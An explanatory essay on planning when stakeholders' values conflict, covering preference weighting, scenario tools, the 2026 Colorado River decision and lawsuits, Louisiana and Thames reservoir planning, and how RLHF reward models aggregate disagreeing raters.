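No design was in every stakeholder's top tenth. The cheapest design ranked between about 50th and 200th and was in the top tenth for only three people. Most stakeholders would therefore pay more for improvements on other objectives, if their stated weights are right.

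Compromise may still be possible without a shared favourite, because each person gave several designs nearly the same score. A design could therefore fall outside someone's top 69 and still score only slightly below their favourite. Ranks hide this, but a regret table calculated from the same scores would show it. The stakeholders also agreed on parts of the system, since every design in each person's top tenth used the deep geothermal plant and the data centre's waste heat at full capacity. They disagreed mainly about whether the remaining heat should come from electricity or biomass. The study identifies a possible settlement but does not test it, and Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop to discuss the disagreement.

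The rankings left out some of what the stakeholders asked for. Several considered technical reliability important, but the model did not represent it. Others proposed using waste heat from a nearby sewage works or building a heat store, but the researchers had no cost data for either.

### How the question changes the weight

Decision analysts have long known that the weights people state depend partly on how the analysts ask for them. One cause is the range of outcomes people are shown. When the range widens, moving from worst to best is a bigger improvement and should get more weight, but people tend to increase the weight too little.

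Suppose a resident gives 100 points to the river and 80 to supply, which makes w 0.44 and puts C ahead. Adding plan D from the earlier example then extends the river scale down to 0. If the resident's values have not changed, supply should now get about 62 points for every 100 given to the river. If the resident gives supply more than 78, the formula recommends A. The swing method can prevent the reversal that D caused in the normalised score, but only if people notice the new range and adjust their points for most of the change.

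The Bochum interviews were susceptible to this problem. The ranges came from all 691 designs, including some with idle plants that made investment costs and staffing needs very high. A stakeholder who did not allow for the widened range would have given each euro of investment too little weight.

Splitting an objective can also raise its weight. Suppose another resident gives 100 points to supply and 80 to river health, so A wins by 58.9 to 51.1. The analyst then replaces river health with fish stocks and water quality, giving each plan the same rating on both as it had on river health. To be consistent, the resident should divide the 80 points between them. But each sounds important by itself, and if the resident gives them 60 points each, the river's share of the total weight rises from 44 to 55 percent and C wins by 58.2 to 51.8.

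In Bochum, three of the 11 objectives concerned economic performance, and each of the other four groups had two. Someone who gave the same answer for all 11 would put 27 percent of the weight on economics and 18 percent on each of the other groups. Bergup and colleagues do not estimate how much either effect changed their results. An analyst could check by asking the same person to weigh the five groups as well as the 11 objectives, then discussing any contradiction with that person. An AI adviser that asked for weights in conversation would need the same check, since it would also have to decide how to divide the objectives and which ranges to mention.

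### Feeding preferences back into the search

A planner can ask people to choose designs they like and infer their priorities from those choices, instead of asking them for weights. In *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024) tried this on a model of Portugal's energy system, using five simulated preferences: low energy imports, wind farms spread across regions, little new infrastructure, little reliance on large projects that need central planning, and little hydrogen. Interviews in Portugal had suggested these preferences, but no real stakeholder reacted to the designs.

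The procedure began with 260 carbon-neutral designs that cost at most 10 percent more than the cheapest. For each preference, the researchers took the 10 percent of designs that best satisfied it and picked one at random as the stakeholders' favourite. A program compared each favourite with the average design and flagged any technology that differed by more than 15 percent. A second search then produced 270 new designs by pushing the flagged technologies further in the same direction.

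About 1 percent of the designs in the first set came close to the best compromise, compared with about 18 percent in the second. One compromise in the second set spread wind farms much more evenly across the country than any in the first, and did about as well on the other preferences. But fewer designs in the second set met the preference for little new infrastructure, because the search pushes the capacity of particular technologies to extremes.

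The 18 percent figure depends on how Lombardi and Pfenninger scored compromise, which was to add up performance on the five preferences with equal weights. Under such a formula, a design that scores 1 on four preferences and 0 on the fifth totals 4, while one that scores 0.75 on all five totals 3.75. The first would count as nearer to consensus even though one group gets nothing.

The step that infers preferences can also produce preferences that nobody holds. From the favourite design with little hydrogen, the program inferred a dislike of electrolysers, which make hydrogen, and a liking for solar farms and new power lines. Someone who chose that design only to avoid hydrogen would then see more designs with many solar farms. With real stakeholders, the method would start from the five designs that people chose most often, so a small group's favourite might have no effect on the search.

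### Scenarios and forecasts in a fishery

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports a controlled experiment on whether the way a computer tool displays information affects what people choose. Participants recommended a policy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and great uncertainty. One group used a version of the tool that displayed a set of distinct scenarios, and the other used a version that displayed forecasts.

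Andrew Parker, who worked on the experiment, gave more detail in a talk covered by *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two versions. Of the 79 possible policy combinations, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust. A person choosing at random from the 18 would pick a robust one 28 percent of the time.

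The two groups explored the options in similar ways, and equal numbers found a policy with a high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. Members of the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had imagined a single future and planned for it. The probabilities, which only the forecast group had, did not appear to help.

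Random assignment makes it likely that the display caused the difference. Whether the difference was an improvement depends on the task. The researchers designed the task so that some policies were robust and also had a high expected value, so participants could be cautious while giving up little expected value. In a real decision, a robust plan may do worse on average, and a display that draws attention to the worst case would then push people towards one side of a value trade-off. An AI adviser's choice between scenarios and forecasts could have a similar effect, although the experiment did not involve an AI adviser.

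The researchers originally planned a harder test. According to Columbia Climate School's project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the initial options would leave out an adaptive strategy that satisfied the conflicting objectives over a wide range of conditions, and the main measure would be how often participants discovered it. The published finding is about which strategies people chose, so it gives less support to the idea that scenarios help people invent new options. That idea matters for disputes over values because a new plan can sometimes remove the need to agree on a weight.

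Parker also warned that a vivid description can make an unlikely future seem likely, and that listing several scenarios can suggest that they are all equally probable. Added detail makes this worse, because people may judge a "hot, urbanised future" more likely than a "hot future", although the first can never be more probable. Scenario discovery often produces rules that combine conditions in this way. Parker stressed that researchers have hardly studied these effects in scenario planning, partly because scenario planners are few and their time is expensive.

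### Rules that people can read

Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested the output of scenario discovery with two experiments and a set of interviews, reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. The experiments concerned the slanted boundaries that result when an algorithm combines several inputs into one, which can often describe failures more accurately and with fewer conditions. Participants liked the added accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in meaning.

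For example, a fall in inflow and a rise in demand both reduce the water left over, so a rule about their total is easy to grasp. On the basin map, for falls in inflow of up to 10 percent, plan A wins roughly when w minus one hundredth of the percentage fall is above 0.5. This condition fits better than a box, but it is more awkward because it combines a value (w) with a fact (the fall in inflow). If the experimental result carries over, people would find such a rule unattractive. It would also defeat the purpose of the map, since two residents on opposite sides of the line could not tell whether they disagreed about values or about the fall in inflow.

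In the interviews, experts found traditional scenarios, written from qualitative judgment, easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and making choices. A planning team could reasonably use written scenarios early on and computed ones once people have to choose. But the findings are experts' opinions about usefulness, and someone who has never seen a simulation might respond differently.

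### Tests of trade-off displays

Osika and colleagues, in their survey of methods for choosing from a Pareto set, describe a 2022 experiment by Bianchi Dy and colleagues that compared four common displays: parallel-axis plots, scatter plots of pairs of objectives, heat maps and radar charts. Dy and colleagues measured how chart complexity, the number of options and objectives, and people's experience affected the speed and accuracy of decisions. They found a limit on how many dimensions a person can consider at once, so even a well-drawn chart of all 11 Bochum objectives may not help people decide. Scatter plots show only two objectives at a time, but covering every pair of 11 objectives would take 55 plots.

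Experiments that measure accuracy need questions with correct answers, so they can show whether people read a chart properly, but not which plan people should choose when their values conflict.

Work with real stakeholders has had mixed results. Bergup and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Vågerö and colleagues let stakeholders explore a large set of energy designs with an interactive tool. Participants seemed willing to accept higher costs for improvements elsewhere, as in Bochum. But the researchers chose the performance measures and inferred participants' preferences largely from the technologies participants selected, which carries the same risk as in the case of the solar farms in Portugal. In another 2025 study, by Katharina Esser and colleagues, stakeholders found the large set of designs difficult to interpret. Controlled tests of Ceyhan's ParetoChat, the newest conversational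 tool covered earlier, have so far used only simulated users.

Osika and colleagues complained in 2023 that most tools were made for researchers and engineers, although the person deciding might be a city councillor. They found few systematic studies of who the decision-makers are or what help they need, and wrote that much of the work relied on assumptions or anecdotes. They also wrote that people usually have preferences about results, such as cleaner air, but have to approve actions, such as a particular boiler. A display that covers only the results leaves out the actions, which people will also argue about.

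### Shortcuts through a long list

With five objectives, a Pareto set can contain hundreds of options, but people usually want only one. Osika and colleagues review ways to shorten the list. All of these methods save effort, but each can favor some objectives over others, a choice the Pareto set had left open.

The simplest shortcut is to highlight the best option on each objective. In the basin, this draws attention to A and C and away from B. Osika and colleagues caution that such extreme solutions may not be the most suitable.

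*Clustering* puts similar options into groups, so that people can look at one representative of each. Suppose the authority has five plans.

| Plan | Water supply | River health |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| A2 | 85 | 28 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| C2 | 28 | 85 |
| C | 20 | 90 |

If the analyst asks for two groups and represents each by its most central plan, the residents see A2 and C2. B joins one of the groups and isn't shown. With three groups, B gets its own, so the number of groups determines whether anyone considers a compromise. A user has no reason to suspect that this setting matters. Clustering also depends on how each measure is scaled. If the river rating runs from 0 to 10, the distance between plans depends almost entirely on supply.

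Analysts can group options by their results or by the actions they involve, and the two groupings may not match. For example, two plans with the same ratings might flood different villages. Osika and colleagues describe a method by Ulrich (2013) that treats clustering as a problem with two objectives and searches for groups that are compact and well separated in both results and actions.

*Filtering* removes options that miss a standard, and whoever sets the first filter can largely settle the dispute. If the residents first demand at least 60 on supply, only A and A2 remain, and A2 is better for the river. If they first demand at least 60 on the river, only C2 and C remain, and C2 is better for supply. An analyst can reduce the first filter's influence by showing people how many plans each filter removes and what those plans offered.

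Other methods plot options with many objectives on a two-dimensional map, or learn rules that separate good options from bad ones. The map cannot preserve all the distances between options, so two plans that appear close together may differ on the objective a resident cares about most. A decision tree can produce readable rules, but if it learns from options that someone has marked as preferred, the rules reflect that person's values.

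In *interactive search*, people state their preferences as the search proceeds. Osika and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often work out what they want only when they have to choose, which favours this approach. But the result can depend on the starting point. A resident who starts at A and asks for a slightly healthier river may stop at A2, but might have stopped at C2 if they had started at C.

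The formula behind the questions also matters. Suppose a resident prefers B to A and also prefers B to C. Under a weighted sum, the first answer means w is below 0.43, and the second means w is above 0.57. A system using that formula would have to treat one of the answers as a mistake, although the resident has been consistent. With the power mean from the Bochum study, any w between 0.43 and 0.57 fits both answers.

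## What happened when planning agencies used these methods

When a public agency chooses a plan, some people lose water, land or money, and they can lobby, vote or sue. Planners have used the methods described so far for such decisions on the Colorado River, on the Louisiana coast and in the water supply of south-east England. None of these cases involved an AI adviser. The Colorado River has the fullest recent record, and the dispute over it is now in court.

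### The Colorado River study of 2012

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its main dams, first used Robust Decision Making there in its 2012 Basin Study. RAND researchers simulated the river under many combinations of future flow, water demand and operating rules. They then used scenario discovery to find the conditions in which the system would run short of water.

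The public and the agencies had suggested roughly 150 ways to save water or add to the supply, but they disagreed about which were acceptable. The study team therefore built four portfolios of projects. One favoured projects that were sure to yield water, and another favoured low energy use and less harm to the environment. A third included every project from those two, and the fourth included only the projects that appeared in both. The portfolios represented competing values as lists of acceptable projects, without any weights. Both sides could start on the projects in the fourth portfolio without settling their differences.

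Nobody chose a portfolio, because the study was never meant to end in a decision. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, by Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, still lists this work with the seven states among the successful uses of these methods and credits it with identifying strategies that could make the basin less vulnerable. The success was modest, since no state had to give up water as a result.

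### Testing new rules for two reservoirs

The 2007 rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the Colorado River's two largest reservoirs, were due to expire in 2026, so the Bureau of Reclamation had to analyse possible replacements. According to its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), the modellers combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, which gave 1,200 futures. They simulated every plan in each future from 2027 to 2060.

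The modellers measured robustness by satisficing, meaning whether performance met set thresholds. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month, which is 10 feet above the level at which Glen Canyon Dam can no longer generate power. They ran more than 100 analyses of robustness and vulnerability, covering 17 "resources" that included water deliveries, electricity, fish and air quality.

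This approach kept the objectives separate, so Reclamation did not have to weight fish against electricity. But the goals are value judgments too. Under the 3,500-foot goal, a single month below that level counts the same as 20 years below it. Reclamation's staff set some goals themselves and worked out others with federal agencies, scientists and consultants, in three to six meetings for each resource.

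To find out when each plan fails, the modellers ran PRIM on one measure of river flow at a time, which kept the results easy to read. Under one plan, for example, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre of land one foot deep.) The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials can therefore see that the plan is likely to fail if those conditions return, without having to agree on how probable a drought is.

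All 15 measures that the modellers tested describe river flow. The analysis could therefore show how much water a plan needs, but not which values would lead someone to prefer a different plan. The map of weights and inflow described earlier would show both.

### Whose plans made the list

The Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026) describes the six plans in the final analysis. (The Interior Department is Reclamation's parent department.)

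| Plan | Where it came from | Largest modelled cut in deliveries from Lake Mead, in million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | Required by environmental law | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | Designed to work without new agreements | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | Ideas that Reclamation explored with the seven states | 2.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others | 3.0 |
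| Preferred Alternative | Developed in spring 2026, when the states had not agreed | 3.6 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | A proposal from conservation groups | 4.0 |

The plans also distribute the cuts differently. Basic Coordination follows legal priority, so the holders of the newest rights lose water first, while Enhanced Coordination cuts everyone's water proportionally.

Reclamation and its partners had built a website to help people outside the agency design plans like these. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool*, users can combine rules for the two reservoirs in up to 48 ways and compare hundreds of strategies across more than 8,000 combinations of conditions. One aim, according to RiverWare's *Post-2026 Web Tool Overview* (2023), was to let everyone explore strategies "on an equal basis". By November 2025 the site had 791 registered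 users, who had created 356 strategies.

Reclamation credits the tool with a major role in shaping the conservation groups' plan and says it helped federal agencies set the goals behind Enhanced Coordination. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Tool to be presented at WaterSciCon24* (2024) reports that the tool was used in the negotiations. Both organisations helped build the tool. Their claim about the list of plans is plausible because a group without its own river model could now develop a proposal in enough detail for the government to analyse.

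Its effect on the negotiators is much harder to establish. *The Colorado River enters the courts* (Rothberg, 2026) notes that the talks were mostly private and left little official record. The tool also keeps the source of every strategy anonymous. A state can therefore test a concession without revealing it to the others, but an outside evaluator can't find out whether any state did so.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

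The Bureau of Reclamation's January 2026 draft named no preferred plan, so that the states would still have room to agree on one. McNeece (2026) wrote in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* that the Colorado River talks had stalled by then, while the agency's experts had kept working on their 1,600-page report. The public submitted more than 18,000 comments, most of them form letters, according to Eos. The Interior Secretary brought the seven governors together several times, but they did not reach a deal.

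The Interior Department (2026) announced on August 21 that Secretary Doug Burgum had signed the decision, which sets up a framework for 2027 to 2036. The department will issue detailed rules under this framework for about two years at a time. The framework allows cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to Arizona, California and Nevada, which normally receive 7.5 million between them, but it doesn't settle how large the cuts will be or how the three states will share them. The law firm Clark Hill's *Colorado River Operations After 2026* concludes that the final analysis leaves the hardest disputes over allocation unresolved.

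This openness also limits what the robustness results can show. To test the framework, the modellers had to assume particular cuts and ways of sharing them. The department says it may adopt different ones, so the scores are for one example of the framework, which may differ from the rules that states will have to follow. The decision also says that the framework "appropriately balances system tradeoffs", but it gives no weights that a critic could check.

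Nevada sued on August 24. Arizona joined the case in October (Heath, 2026, *'Drawing a line in the sand'*). In early November, the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). The case was still pending in December, when a large Arizona water district was waiting for the court's permission to join. In *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026), the chair of the Colorado River Research Group, an independent group of scholars, writes that the system for governing the river has collapsed and that courts are replacing negotiation between states.

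### Forecasts, values or legal rights?

The states disagree mainly about who must use less water, not about the forecast. All of them have watched the reservoirs fall, and natural flow has averaged only 10.3 million acre-feet over the last seven years. According to Las Vegas Weekly, the downstream states (Arizona, California and Nevada) want the upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) to accept mandatory cuts too, and the upstream states reply that they already use less than their allocation.

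A legal question about the 1922 compact that divided the river underlies this. Under the compact, the upstream states will not cause the flow to the downstream states to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years, an average of 7.5 million a year. The downstream states read this as a promise to deliver that much water, but the upstream states think they break it only if their own use, rather than drought, causes the shortfall.

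Suppose, to simplify, that the upstream states use 4 million acre-feet a year, and leave out evaporation and Mexico's share. Inside Climate News' *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds Over Colorado River* puts the river's long-run average flow at about 14.7 million. That would leave 10.7 million for the downstream states, so nobody would need to interpret the compact. A flow of 10.3 million would leave them 6.3 million. The upstream states would then have to cut their use by 1.2 million under the downstream reading but not at all under their own, so both sides could accept the same forecast and still be 1.2 million acre-feet apart. The legal question starts to matter when flow drops below 11.5 million, and the states can learn from a better forecast only how often that will happen.

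The dispute is also about values, because one side argues that fairness means sharing a loss and the other that it means recognising those who have already used less. But a state that believes it has a legal right to water has little reason to weigh that right against other objectives.

In its lawsuit, Nevada objects to how the department framed the problem. The state argues that the department should have analysed options that match the downstream states' reading of the compact, according to *Nevada launches legal war over Trump’s Colorado River plan* (Snider, 2026). Whatever the court decides, testing the plans against more futures could not have made up for a missing option. Modellers could have run each plan under both readings of the compact, just as they ran it under different flows, and shown how much water depends on which reading applies.

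The dispute narrowed on one point when the three downstream states proposed a way to share a cut of 1.25 million acre-feet in each of the next two years. KUNC's *Nevada sues federal government over Lower Basin water cuts* (2026) gives the amounts.

| State | Normal allocation (acre-feet) | Proposed cut | Share of allocation lost | Cut if all three lost the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 | 27% | 467,000 |
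| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 | 10% | 733,000 |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 | 17% | 50,000 |

Arizona gives up far more than a proportional share and California far less. This fits their legal positions, since much of Arizona's supply ranks behind California's in a shortage. The figures therefore don't show what the states agree is fair. With larger cuts, Nevada's governor says, the state could eventually lose more than 70 percent of its allocation. Its proportional share of the maximum cut of 3 million acre-feet would be 40 percent of its allocation. WRRC's *Nevada Sues Over New Colorado River Plan’s ‘Devasting’ Cuts* (2026) notes that the upstream states face no mandatory cuts.

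### Louisiana: dividing the budget first

Louisiana has lost roughly 2,000 square miles of coastal land since the 1930s, and storms do more damage as the marshes disappear. The state's Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority revises its 50-year, $50 billion coastal plan every few years. For the 2012 version, RAND researchers worked with the authority to build a planning tool. Other models first estimated how several hundred possible projects would affect flood damage and land area under different assumptions about sea-level rise and other conditions. The tool then searched for the sets of projects that would prevent the most damage and keep the most land, given limits on money, sediment and river water.

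The authority divided the budget between flood protection and restoration instead of putting a price on marsh, and the tool looked for the best projects within each part. Planners could try several splits, see what would be lost under each, and add minimum standards for other concerns, such as habitat. The 2017 and 2023 plans each set aside about $25 billion for flood protection and about $25 billion for restoration.

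Splitting a budget equally between flood protection and restoration implies a value weight, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose the last billion dollars spent on flood protection prevents $40 million of damage a year, while the last billion spent on restoration keeps 5 square miles of marsh. An authority satisfied with this split is valuing each square mile at $8 million a year in prevented damage. If dredging became cheaper and the last billion kept 10 square miles, the same split would imply a value of $4 million. Residents may find a budget easier to discuss than a weight, but they need to see both to know what they are accepting.

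The authority chose the split and the projects after consulting groups that included the fishing, shipping and energy industries. The state legislature then approved the plan. This looks more successful than the Colorado River case, and the agreement on a long list of projects was real, but the accounts crediting the planning tool come largely from RAND and the authority. Louisiana was also deciding how to spend money, much of it from the settlement over the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, while the Colorado states were deciding who should lose water.

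Agreement was weaker where a project clearly harmed some groups. The Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion would have carried sediment from the Mississippi into a shrinking basin south of New Orleans, along with fresh water that harms oysters and brown shrimp. Fishing communities and the local parish government fought the project. Construction began in 2023, but the state cancelled the project in July 2025, citing its cost of about $3 billion and the threat to fisheries. A coastwide total of land saved includes the new marsh but leaves out the harm to people who fish in that basin.

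### South-east England: a reservoir that cannot wait

Six water companies plan together for south-east England under the name Water Resources South East. Under official guidance, they should produce a "best value" plan, which means they must consider more than the lowest cost. The group compared the costs of programmes of reservoirs, pipelines, water recycling and leak repairs, and scored the programmes on criteria such as carbon emissions, biodiversity, customers' preferences and resilience.

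It combined these scores with adaptive planning. The plan has nine pathways that share the same early years and then branch, depending on population growth, climate change and how much the companies must cut the water they take from rivers. The companies can put off some projects until they know which branch they are on.

The companies cannot put off the most disputed project, a reservoir near Abingdon in Oxfordshire that would hold 150 million cubic metres. It would take well over a decade to plan and build, so they have to commit before the pathways separate. An adaptive plan can avoid forecasts only for decisions that can wait, so this choice still depends on how much weight they give to slow or fast growth in demand. Suppose the reservoir costs 10 units on every pathway, while a set of smaller projects costs 6 if demand grows slowly and 16 if it grows fast. With equal weights, the smaller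 projects cost 11 on average, so the reservoir is cheaper. The smaller projects become cheaper if slow growth gets more than 60 percent of the weight.

That helps explain why objectors attacked the forecasts. Local councils and campaigners such as the Group Against Reservoir Development argued that the companies had overstated future need and could do more about leaks. They preferred a pipeline to bring water from the River Severn, and objected to the reservoir's cost, its size, the flood risk and the damage to the countryside. Some of these points are factual, while others concern values, such as how much water to leave in chalk streams. Another question of values, which a single "best value" total can hide, is how much disruption one district should accept so that London and other areas have enough water.

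The companies chose the programme, and in 2024 the government approved Thames Water's plan, which includes the reservoir. The analysis may have helped the six companies agree with one another, but it did not settle their dispute with people who live near the site. Objectors continued to oppose the reservoir and gained a new argument in 2025, when Thames Water sharply raised its cost estimate.

### How much the IPCC has used these methods

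The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for 195 governments, has adopted the field's ideas more than its procedures. Lempert and colleagues write that economists tried to put a money value on worldwide climate damage in the IPCC's second assessment, in 1995. The economists could not agree on a discount rate, and they argued most fiercely over how to value a human life in rich and poor countries. For the next four assessments, the IPCC largely left it to politicians to decide how much warming is dangerous.

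The 2001 assessment discussed Robust Decision Making in a chapter on decision frameworks. Guidance for the 2007 round recommended giving governments information that would help them avoid bad outcomes in a wide range of futures, but included no method for doing this. The sixth assessment, completed in 2023, was the first to define "deep uncertainty" in its glossary, and the definition covers disagreement over how to value outcomes.

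The clearest uses of these methods in practice deal with uncertainty about facts. For sea-level rise, the IPCC now reports poorly understood ice-sheet processes alongside better-established ones, so that planners can prepare for both. It also shows the range of dates when the sea might reach a given height, which helps a city decide when to raise a wall. The IPCC working group on cutting emissions has used the methods less explicitly than the group on adapting to climate change, even though the simulation studies found that value weights matter greatly in emissions policy.

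The IPCC's sixth assessment states with "high confidence" that these methods are helping people make timely decisions and avoid foreseeable harm. Most of the researchers who wrote this history have also been IPCC authors, and several helped develop the methods. The IPCC does not choose policies, so its use of the term shows that the ideas have reached governments, but not that they have settled any dispute.

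### Why cases are weak evidence of influence

None of these cases has a comparison group, so it is hard to tell whether the methods affected the outcomes. The Colorado states reached agreements in 2007 and 2019 without the web tool, and failed in 2026 with it. This doesn't show that the tool did harm, because there was far less water left to divide. Similarly, Louisiana's legislature might have approved a coastal plan without RAND's optimisation. Evaluators could learn more by having outsiders interview each party about what it would accept, before and after it sees the analysis. Where many small agencies face similar decisions, researchers could give the tool to a random half of them.

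The people who built the tools also wrote most of the accounts of how well the tools worked. They know the details best, but they have reasons to count training sessions, users and published analyses as success. Reclamation says the work strengthened relationships across the basin but offers no measure of this. The claim may still be true, and those relationships may matter in later talks.

Even a perfect analysis doesn't change each party's bargaining power, which depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail. Suppose a compromise would require the upstream states to give up 0.5 million acre-feet a year. Without a deal they lose nothing, unless a court adopts the downstream states' reading of the compact and makes them give up 1.2 million. If they care only about the average loss, they should accept the compromise only if they think the chance of such a ruling is above about 42 percent.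 They could refuse it even if they agreed with every number in a regret table showing that it is the best plan for the basin as a whole.

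## How preference training merges people who disagree

The people whose choices shape a chatbot rarely find out how the developer combined their views with everyone else's, whereas the seven Colorado River states could see a plan they disagreed with and go to court. Many developers use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they fit a reward model to the choices of many raters and train the chatbot on that model's scores.

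### From choices to scores

The reward model gives any answer y a score r(y). Developers usually link these scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y beats y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if y leads by 1 point, it predicts that raters will choose y 73 percent of the time. The developer fits the model by adjusting the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model on these scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behavior.

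Suppose raters compare an answer that recommends plan A for the river basin with one that recommends plan C. Sixty percent slightly prefer A, valuing it at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C at 0.5. The other 40 percent strongly prefer C, valuing it at 0.9 and A at 0.1. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons and ends up ahead by ln(60/40), or 0.41 points. Training therefore favours A, although raters value A at 0.40 on average and C at 0.66.

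The scores would be the same if the 60 percent felt strongly and the 40 percent hardly cared, or if all the raters were unsure and each picked A six times in ten. The formula cannot distinguish divided raters from hesitant ones, so it models the 40 percent's choices as noise around a shared opinion.

The split is often missing from the training data as well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, which makes a 60 to 40 split look like 100 to 0. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes that typical datasets have only about three raters per item. In the basin example, three random raters would all agree 28 percent of the time, and the data would then show no disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* also collected 25 judgments on each pair of answers to open-ended questions and found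 that raters often disagreed. Automated scores matched human ratings less well where the difference in quality was subtle or contested.

### Why the result is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when raters differ in ways nobody records, such as income, the score fitted by standard training ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers.

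Halpern and colleagues prove that ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate. At the best fit, no small change to any score can improve the predictions, so each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings match. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every answer any score.

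In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. This problem doesn't arise if the unrecorded differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every answer, because the scores then rank answers by average value, as a developer would hope.

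A Borda count also depends on which answers are in the pool, much as minimax regret depended on plan R. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank the basin plans A, B, C and 40 percent rank them C, B, A. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and C wins 40 percent. Now add two clumsier wordings of the answer that recommends C, which every rater ranks just below the original. C still wins only 40 percent of its comparisons with A and B, but it wins all of its comparisons with the rewordings, so its average rises to 70 percent and passes A's 60 percent. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the pool, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

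In practice, a reward model can do worse than a Borda count. It scores every possible answer with one set of parameters, so improving the fit on some comparisons can worsen it on others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. The proof constructs a case where this happens but doesn't show how common such cases are.

Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by underrating the strongest rival to their favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person picked at random.

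Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 percent when the researchers used each kind of data alone. A developer can take a low figure as a sign that the raters were applying different standards, but can't tell from it what the standards are or who holds them.

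The researchers also tried prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The standard model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. One of the new models did so 32 percent of the time when it used average scores, but 13 percent when it used the low end of each answer's range of scores. The improvement came from this cautious rule, which is similar to maximin and is a value judgment.

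### How much welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average value by the average value that training delivers. *Distortion* is this ratio in the worst case. In the basin example, the ratio is 0.66/0.40, or 1.65.

Their theory assumes that people sometimes pick the answer they like less, mostly when they value the two almost equally. The parameter β sets how reliably choices follow values. If β is 5, the raters who slightly prefer A pick it only 62 percent of the time, while those who strongly prefer C pick C 98 percent of the time. A then wins only 38 percent of all comparisons, and C correctly gets the higher score. Once β exceeds about 16, A again wins most comparisons and gets the higher score. This happens because how often people pick the answer they like less indicates how strongly they feel,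 and that information disappears as their choices become more consistent.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in an average comparison. Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF, by contrast, can grow exponentially with β once training includes the penalty for straying from earlier behaviour.

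*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compared and the answers the model gave before RLHF. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion. Developers can therefore avoid much of the loss by asking raters to compare the model's own answers.

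These guarantees concern average welfare and do not protect a minority. If raters choose consistently in the basin example, Nash learning recommends A every time, because 60 percent prefer it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group that the developer names in advance, even when groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning, so it got about 93 percent of the value of its best fixed option instead of 78 percent.

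The method achieves this by giving different groups different answers. That works for coffee, but the river authority can carry out only one plan. An adviser that recommended A to the towns and C to the anglers would please both groups without resolving their dispute.

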